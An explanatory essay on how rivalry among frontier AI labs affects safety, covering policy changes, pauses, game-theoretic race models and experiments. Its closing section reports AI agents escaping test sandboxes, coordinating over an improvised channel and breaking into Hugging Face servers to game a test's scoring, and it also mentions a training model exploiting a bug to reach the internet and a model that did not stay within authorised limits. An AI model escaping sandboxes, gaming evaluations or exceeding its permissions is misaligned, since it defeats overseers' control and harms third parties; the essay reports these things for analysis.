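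Competition's role here is only an inference. No insider is known to have said that Google or xAI skipped the report to save time, and writing up tests takes much less time than running them. A more worrying possibility is that the companies had done little testing, which competition might or might not explain. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same rivals as xAI and did publish reports on their main models, so differences between the companies must also matter.

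If the lead changes every seven weeks, a report that comes three weeks late is missing for much of the time a model is likely to be the most capable one available. Outsiders who wanted to object to the release would have had no information on which to base an objection until the model was already in wide use.

### Promises that mention rivals

There is less need to guess why companies changed their written policies, because in two cases they mentioned their competitors in the text.

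OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on the clause about relaxing its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had left a different change off its list of changes. It no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose.

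The clause about rivals makes some sense for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people break into computers, criminals will use that one, and OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second badly controlled system adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI's framework covers both kinds of danger, since self-improvement is one of the three areas it tracks, but the clause does not distinguish between them. The condition about overall risk might rule out the bad cases, but OpenAI would judge whether it was met.

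The promise to remain more protective than the rival is also weaker than it sounds, because the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone. If two careful companies adopt the clause and a third releases something dangerous with almost no safeguards, the careful two could relax until they were only slightly better than the third and still keep their word.

It is unclear whether the clause is still in force. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the framework's old threshold to classify the company's new model. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for documenting that a training run is safe before the run continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published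 on November 18, describes stricter practice at every stage from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has used or withdrawn the clause. Since the summer, it has tightened its requirements without waiting for rivals.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The report is therefore too uncertain to be strong evidence that competition has made companies release too soon.

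Anthropic's change went further. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. On February 24, 2026, it dropped this promise in a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is probably the clearest documented effect of competition on any leading company's safety policy, because the new rule depends on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is.

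Anthropic could defend the change with its usual argument about reckless rivals, which implies that keeping a promise to stop whatever they do could cause harm. But the old promise was useful because staff, customers and governments could hold Anthropic to it without first agreeing about who was ahead and how reckless they were. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's later pledge to slow down only if every rival did too, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

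Anthropic could still pause after dropping its promise to do so, and within nine months it had delayed a training run on its own.

### Models held back and training stopped

The companies held back more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Anthropic began with Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their own software. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. On June 2 it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The blogger eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, relays Anthropic's forecast that many other companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. If that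 forecast was right, holding Mythos back gave defenders a head start but could not keep such abilities out of circulation for long.

OpenAI's first pause came in August. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the level at which its framework requires the strongest cybersecurity safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Many other projects connected with Astra had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten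 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3, six days after restarting the large run and two days after classifying Astra at the critical level.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had meant to keep the model offline. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

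Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on September 30, and about a month later thezvi described Argon as still in its evaluation period. This is the weakest of the cases, because Google often releases models in stages and a limited launch can also help find ordinary faults.

Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, and Amodei says it will wait longer if he is not satisfied by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of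 some advanced models that fell short of its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so nobody can check that the delay took place. This is a fair complaint about the exact number of weeks, but there was some delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and Tech Trenches admits in the same post that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The stronger objection is that the delay hardly affected Anthropic's product releases. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9.

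### Why they held back

Fear of rivals can't have been these companies' only motive, because they showed restraint. But that restraint could have had several causes other than conscience, and they matter for predicting whether it will last.

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The September pause followed a specific failure and presumably lasted as long as OpenAI needed to fix the causes. The August pause had a wider motive, since OpenAI denied that it was only responding to the attack on Hugging Face and said that its models' growing ability called for higher standards anyway. Anthropic insists that no incident or credible fear of one prompted its delay, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two companies. This may be true, but Anthropic had found in the summer that its own models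 had broken into real systems during tests, and it is hard to believe that this did not influence what its leaders thought sufficient in November.

If incidents are the main cause of restraint, AI companies will learn as most industries do, becoming more cautious after failures, roughly in proportion to how frightening the last one was. That would not help in the case MIRI fears most, in which no smaller failure comes first.

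The California and European Union laws on catastrophic AI risk do not appear to have required any of the pauses. They now require the largest developers to describe how they manage such risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets those baseline requirements, and is separate from its Preparedness Framework, though the two overlap. thezvi says Anthropic likewise wrote one document for California's law and keeps another "for real". The prospect of stricter laws may have had more effect, since a company that wants to help write the rules has a reason to look responsible first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that when Anthropic announced its delay, pressure for new restrictions was growing in Washington and the balance of power there was about to shift.

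Concern for reputation is harder to separate from principle, because a cautious decision can also be good business. Anthropic tells investors that mishandling safety would damage its brand and its results. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but also notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore very weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

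Self-interest can also favour safety. A large part of Anthropic's delay is for protecting its model weights against theft. A stolen frontier model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would also help a competitor, and Anthropic is extending the protection to its research secrets. Even a company with no concern for humanity might spend six weeks on that, but it would be less likely to move its senior engineers to alignment or to hold finished models back from sale.

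The best evidence that the companies can resist pressure from their rivals is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within days of the release of Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available. If companies always hurried when they fell behind, OpenAI would have released its next model then. This is only one case, but such cases should not occur if the simple version of the critics' argument is right.

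### What restraint costs

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that holding back has hurt them competitively. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Neither company has published a figure for the financial cost.

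OpenAI's new monitoring of its models gives one figure for the continuing burden of caution. It adds about 20% to the computing the models need, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to everything the company ran, the same chips would do about a sixth less work. This is a serious loss for a company that competes for every chip, though OpenAI evidently considered it bearable.

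The pauses were significant relative to the pace of the industry. Eleven days is more than a fifth of the seven weeks for which a company typically kept the lead on Epoch's index, and six weeks is most of it. Amodei calls his company's delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. But because the delay is to pre-training, Anthropic can continue to improve and sell models built on its existing base. Any commercial harm would come later in 2027, if its next base model comes out after a competitor's.

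Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in capability research. This rule delays its research little for now, but will delay it more as models become more powerful. If a new model makes research 20% faster, the company loses 2.8 days of work at its old speed by waiting. It loses 14 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and 126 if the model makes research ten times as fast. Anthropic will therefore be most tempted to drop the rule when its models are most powerful, which is also when the rule is most needed. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, exempts safety work from it, and decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

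So far, companies have been willing to delay releases by weeks, and in the case of Mythos by a few months. Anthropic's delay is about a ninth of the extra year of alignment work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. At the recent rate, the lead would change hands seven times while a company waited a full year by itself, and no company has yet accepted a loss of that size.

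## What economic models say about rivalry and safety

The companies' record covers only a few years, and nobody has seen how rivals behave when one of them is about to build a superintelligence, so economists try to predict this with models. They specify who the competitors are, what each one wants and what each can do. Then they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so the assumptions deserve most of the scrutiny.

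### A race in one formula

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work often draws on. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

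A large m means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a company may know exactly how much money and talent it has without knowing how hard the AI is to build. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning, instead of letting a rival win safely, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/m. On the other hand, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain no longer exceeds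 the cost, which happens at

s = m/(n × e), or 1 if that is smaller

With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but with five teams the risk is still 60%.

Nobody knows how to measure m or e for the real industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that the risk rises with enmity and with the rewards for cutting corners, and usually with the number of teams.

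### Why knowing more can be worse

The surprising result concerns information. The table applies the formulas in the paper to three situations, always with m = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
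| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when the teams do not know where they stand. To see why, suppose that they all do know, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.1. The second team can overtake the leader by being just over 0.1 less safe. With e = 1, it will do so as long as its safety stays above zero, because losing to a rival is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader can only prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.1, so that its rival would have to go below zero. Close races are therefore extremely dangerous, and they are more common when there are many teams. With m = 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five.

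A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. More teams usually mean more danger, but if capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Frontier companies look most like the teams in the bottom row, since they publish test scores when they release a model and outsiders rank them. The race is also close, since the lead on Epoch's index changed hands about every seven weeks, and in this model that combination is the dangerous one. However, each team chooses its level of safety only once and somebody always builds the AI, so the model can't be used to tell whether rivals who watch each other might agree to stop. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

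### Speed and safety from one budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited money between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in what they call doom.

If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms still race, although even the winner can expect to lose from achieving AGI.

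A firm can rationally join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm's payoff is 100 if it wins safely, −100 if AGI causes doom, and 0 if a rival wins safely or nobody builds AGI. The chance of doom is 60%, whoever builds it. A firm that is certain to win can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rival will build AGI regardless, the firm's expected payoff from staying out is −60. Joining gives it an even chance of winning, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 and raises its expected payoff to −40. Dziuda gives the same reasoning in an account of the work published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers teach. She says firms face the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one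 that wins".

The example depends on the newcomer adding little danger. If its entry raised the chance of doom from 60% to 70%, it would still join, with an expected payoff of −55. If its entry raised the chance to 80%, its expected payoff from joining would be −70, and it would do better to stay out.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on how many firms there are. Below the critical number, more resources can make AGI safer, since firms can put them into safety as well as capability. Above it, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. A regulator would have to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number, and nobody has measured that.

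The same work gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, although through a different mechanism from Amodei's. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors face less pressure and should slow down too, even if they don't admire the company or lose recruits to it. But the commitment has to be hard to break, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how easily a company can take one back.

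Bueno de Mesquita also suggests a motive for company leaders who call for regulation. If a rule binds every firm, none has to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a firm may want the rule out of self-interest. This motive is less sinister than wanting to shut out small competitors, but a company could have both.

### When the catastrophe drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even the risk of a very severe disaster won't necessarily make companies hold back if the disaster would hit every competitor equally.

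Tan studies two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. The full model lets the value of AGI change unpredictably over time, but a few symbols are enough to explain the central point. V is the value of deploying first, I is the cost of doing so, S is what the second player gets, and p × D is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage to each player.

Payoff from going first = V − I − p × D

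Payoff from going second = S − p × D

A player prefers to go first whenever V − I is greater than S. The expected loss from catastrophe, p × D, is subtracted from both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice. If V is 50, I is 20, S is 0 and p × D is 200, going first yields −170 and going second yields −200. Going first would still be better by 30 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad.

The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss. In the simplified version, a player deploys if V is above 20, but AGI is worth deploying only if V is above 20 + p × D. The gap between these values widens as the catastrophe gets worse. For the same reason, Tan expects warning disasters to fail to deter deployment. A smaller accident might persuade both players that the danger is greater than they had thought, but that would change both lines by the same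 amount.

The calculation is sound, but it compares going first only with going second. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, far better than −170. Tan leaves out this possibility because the model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. The model therefore shows that fear of a shared catastrophe won't hold back a company that is sure its rival will go ahead, but it leaves open whether the same fear could lead both companies to stop.

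The prediction about warnings has the same weakness. A disaster could prompt a government to ban deployment, or convince one company that the other is now willing to wait, and either would change the choices the companies face. OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face shows that an incident can interrupt a race, though it hardly refutes the prediction, since the attack was far milder than the disasters Tan has in mind.

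The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so S is close to 0. But so far, AI companies that lose the lead have kept selling models and have often regained it. Tan expects AGI to be different because it could improve itself and dominate every other field. If that is right, today's market is not a reliable basis for estimating S.

Tan proposes sharing the prize, which makes going second less bad, and imposing private liability, which makes going first more expensive. In the example, the players have no reason to hurry once the winner must hand over 15 of its 50, because each then gets 15 before counting the catastrophe. Liability eliminates the suicide region when it reaches 2D, because each of the two players loses D in a catastrophe. As with ordinary liability, nobody could collect that sum after an extinction, so Tan's liability proposal depends on the same flaw also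 being able to cause smaller disasters.

### Racing to ruin, or stopping in time

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms stop developing their technology, an option that Tan leaves out. Two firms advance at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. It keeps earning money from the technology it has, but earns less if its rival goes on improving. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends only on whichever firm is further ahead. It ends when both have stopped. A disaster would permanently wipe out both firms' profits.

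Each firm compares the rate at which further development raises its profits with the rate at which it risks disaster. If another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 4%, the firm would like to stop, provided that its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh describe the problem in this second case as "coordination, not competition".

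If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they will not race forever under ordinary conditions. They will develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it believed its rival's technology would stay exactly where it was, which is the most optimistic assumption a firm can make about its prospects. At that upper limit, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. In a July draft, Fudenberg and Koh report that the two limits lie close together in several versions of the model, so in those versions rivals who can observe each other take the technology only slightly further than one firm would alone.

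This is much more optimistic than Tan's conclusion, but it requires that firms can see when a rival stops and trust the rival to be sensible. If firms learn of a stop slowly, racing until the disaster arrives becomes an equilibrium. With a short delay they do stop, but they overshoot by an amount that shrinks with the delay. Even two sensible firms will race until disaster strikes if they suspect strongly enough that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop.

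The upper limit is also unsafe, because a disaster in this model costs a firm only its own profits, so even a monopolist takes too much risk. This is partly why rivalry may add so little risk.

### Where the models disagree

Economists disagree even on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two rivals are the worst case and that having more than two reduces recklessness. A year later, he and his co-authors found that risk grows with the number of firms.

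In the earlier model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but a catastrophe follows if the least restricted system passes some unknown threshold. Only the least careful player affects the risk, so the others can loosen their restrictions to match without adding danger. All players therefore end up at the same level of restriction, and the most reckless player determines what that level can be. With more players, a slight loosening is less likely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players, which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

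Polborn notes that two is the worst number of competitors if winning is worth relatively little to them. By his formula, adding a third makes matters worse once the difference between winning and losing matters more to a player than the difference between losing and dying. The models also differ in that restrictions cost nothing in the first, whereas safety in the later paper takes money away from speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) falls between the two. It finds that research need not rise as the field splits among more laboratories, although total risk does rise with each added laboratory, from one to five, in the cases it calculates.

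The claim that more competitors mean more danger is plausible, but it depends on how much safety costs and how badly companies want to win. It seems more reliable for the change from one developer to two than for further increases, since a single developer has no competitors.

The results on information are also compatible, because they concern different facts. In the 2013 model, knowing how capable a rival is makes a close race more dangerous, while in *Racing to Ruin*, seeing that a rival has stopped usually makes everyone safer. A company could in principle let outsiders confirm that it had halted a training run without revealing how capable its models were, which would provide the safety benefit without the added danger.

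Tan is in the minority on how the size of the danger affects racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, a policy research organisation, modelled the choice between speeding up and holding back as a balance between the advantage of being first and the risk. In Tan's summary, cooperation becomes stable once the risk outweighs the advantage. Likewise, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms always race when the risk is low and they care little about the future, and that higher risk makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. The results differ because the models allow different options. A worse catastrophe gives both sides more reason to stop if they can stop together, but no reason to wait if the rival is certain to go ahead.

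Competition can also make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that choose whether to deploy now or test first and deploy later. Deploying early wins a larger share of the market, but a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience at no cost to itself. When the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, both may rush. When the risk is somewhat higher, each may wait for the other to go first, even if deploying now would give them higher joint profits. When the technology is very likely to be unsafe, both wait, as they would if they cooperated. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI before it does further harm. It therefore suits chatbots and self-driving cars, where a firm can learn from a rival's accident, much better than a system that could permanently take control.

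### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. If that description is right, promises to stop wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each side would break its promise even if it trusted the other to keep theirs.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view but rejects it, arguing that people exaggerate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A simpler objection is that a player who believes winning would kill everyone has no reason to want to win.

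This example shows when that objection holds. Suppose that a company values winning safely at +10, a rival's safe victory at −10, doom at −90, and both companies stopping at 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of doom is the same whether one company builds or two.

| Expected payoff to the company | 5% chance of doom | 30% chance of doom | 100% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
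| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival stops | +5 | −20 | −90 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −27 | −90 |
| It stops, the rival builds | −14 | −34 | −90 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. The company does better by building whether its rival stops (+5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14). At 30% the company prefers to stop if its rival stops, because building alone yields −20, but it still prefers to build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and who will chase hares if they doubt one another. At 100% the company never gains by building.

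The change from one game to the other comes where building alone stops being worthwhile. If W is the value of winning and D the cost of doom, that happens when the chance of doom reaches

W/(W + D)

which is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, in the example. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes an opponent who says that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that secretly builds a safe AI wins outright. By this formula, 50% is the threshold only for someone who thinks that doom is no worse than victory is good. For someone who thinks doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

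At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei described preferences that fit a stag hunt. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would privately hope to carry on while the others paused, but a leader who hoped for that would probably give the same answer in public. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe is at or above the threshold in the example. But he also expects enormous benefits from AI, and if winning were worth 30 instead of 10, the threshold would be 25%.

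Disagreement among competitors about the danger is a more serious problem. If one company puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 30%, the optimist builds regardless of what the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this and also builds, because its payoff is −27 if it builds and −34 if it doesn't. One confident competitor is enough to make everyone race, which resembles Polborn's result about the most reckless player. Convincing the optimist of the danger would then do more good than a treaty that only the pessimists wanted.

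A pessimist does not always have to follow a rival, either. The table is based on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If the company's entry raised the chance of doom from 30% to 40%, building would yield −36 and the company would do better to stay out, even though its rival was going ahead. This added danger is the same quantity, d, that determines whether a careful company should take part at all. People who say the race leaves them no choice are assuming that they add little to the danger.

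An agreement to stop racing is easier to sustain in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it can hold without punishment once each side is sure the other will stop. But getting that assurance may be very hard. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, recalled that when he heard a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Polborn's terms, such a person puts no value on winning compared with the risk, and would never race. Most people will accept some risk to win, as Compton later did, and the project went ahead.

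### People playing the race

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. Participants played in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last.

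Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, whatever the other player did. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or half of it after a tie, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The loser did not face this risk. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

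The payoffs, which a later paper gives in full, show that these groups were playing quite different games. If players never change their choice and the race lasts nine rounds, the average length, Unsafe is clearly better at a maximum risk of 10%, whatever the rival does. At 90%, a player facing a Safe rival can expect about 59 points from Safe and 12 from Unsafe, but against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe is still slightly better, at about 7 points to 5. The high-risk version is therefore close to a stag hunt, in which a player's best choice depends on what the other player is likely to do.

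The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. People chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum. Their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the rival's last move mattered most. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same rose by about 80–90%, other things being equal. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

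Falling behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. After a player had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of being ahead disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need replication before anyone relies on them.

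Even if the result were replicated, the game would still be very different from a race that risks extinction. In the game, the winner's setback hurts only the winner and the loser keeps what it has earned, so players face no shared catastrophe, on which Tan's argument depends, and have no reason to fear a reckless rival's victory. The players also had no boards, regulators or safety teams to restrain them. The experiment does make it more plausible that people in a race respond more to their competitor than to the size of the risk, as OpenAI's clause about rivals would have OpenAI do.

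### Language models playing the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). They tested seven models in races of two to five players. In each round, every player chose before seeing the others' choices, and a separate program kept score.

The models did not share a strategy. Some that chose Unsafe about equally often overall reacted quite differently to their rivals' moves and to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five players, having more competitors did not consistently lead to more or fewer Unsafe choices. This result does not help settle the economists' disagreement about the number of competitors, and the researchers say it does not isolate the effect of adding one.

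The models also answered 41 questions testing whether they understood the game's rules, its scoring and the state of the race. Models could recite the rules well and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate what a choice was worth, so a model may have chosen Unsafe because of an arithmetic mistake. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two choices, could change how they played even though the game was the same.

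## Whether present safeguards work, and whether they would work on far more capable systems

Each company relies on many separate safeguards, which the economists' models treat as a single quantity of safety that the company chooses. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. These incidents give some evidence about whether safeguards hold on current models. Even a safeguard that works well now could fail on far more capable systems if the reasons it works no longer apply.

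### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises in sandboxes, virtual computers cut off from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.) Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it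 sells.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers by illegitimate means, but expected the scoring program to reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were reached, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

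OpenAI had left several safeguards off in these tests to measure what the models could do. Those listed in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) were classifiers that block dangerous requests, an automatic reviewer of agents' actions, and the instructions and software that surround a model in OpenAI's products. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests.

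The main safeguard left on was the sandbox, and it failed. OpenAI's staff also had warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on July 5, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find evidence linking its own agents to it until July 20.

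OpenAI believes the missing safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test it built afterwards, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

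These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them about its own products, and it had improved its monitors with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are so many agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of agents would attack other systems without safeguards and 0.05% would do so with them. Among 20,000 agents, ten would still attack. In July, hundreds of agents joined in after one of them found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked.

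The models' own training was also supposed to prevent this. Some agents refused, writing that the attack was unethical, and a few tried to stop the others. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, generally after recognising in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

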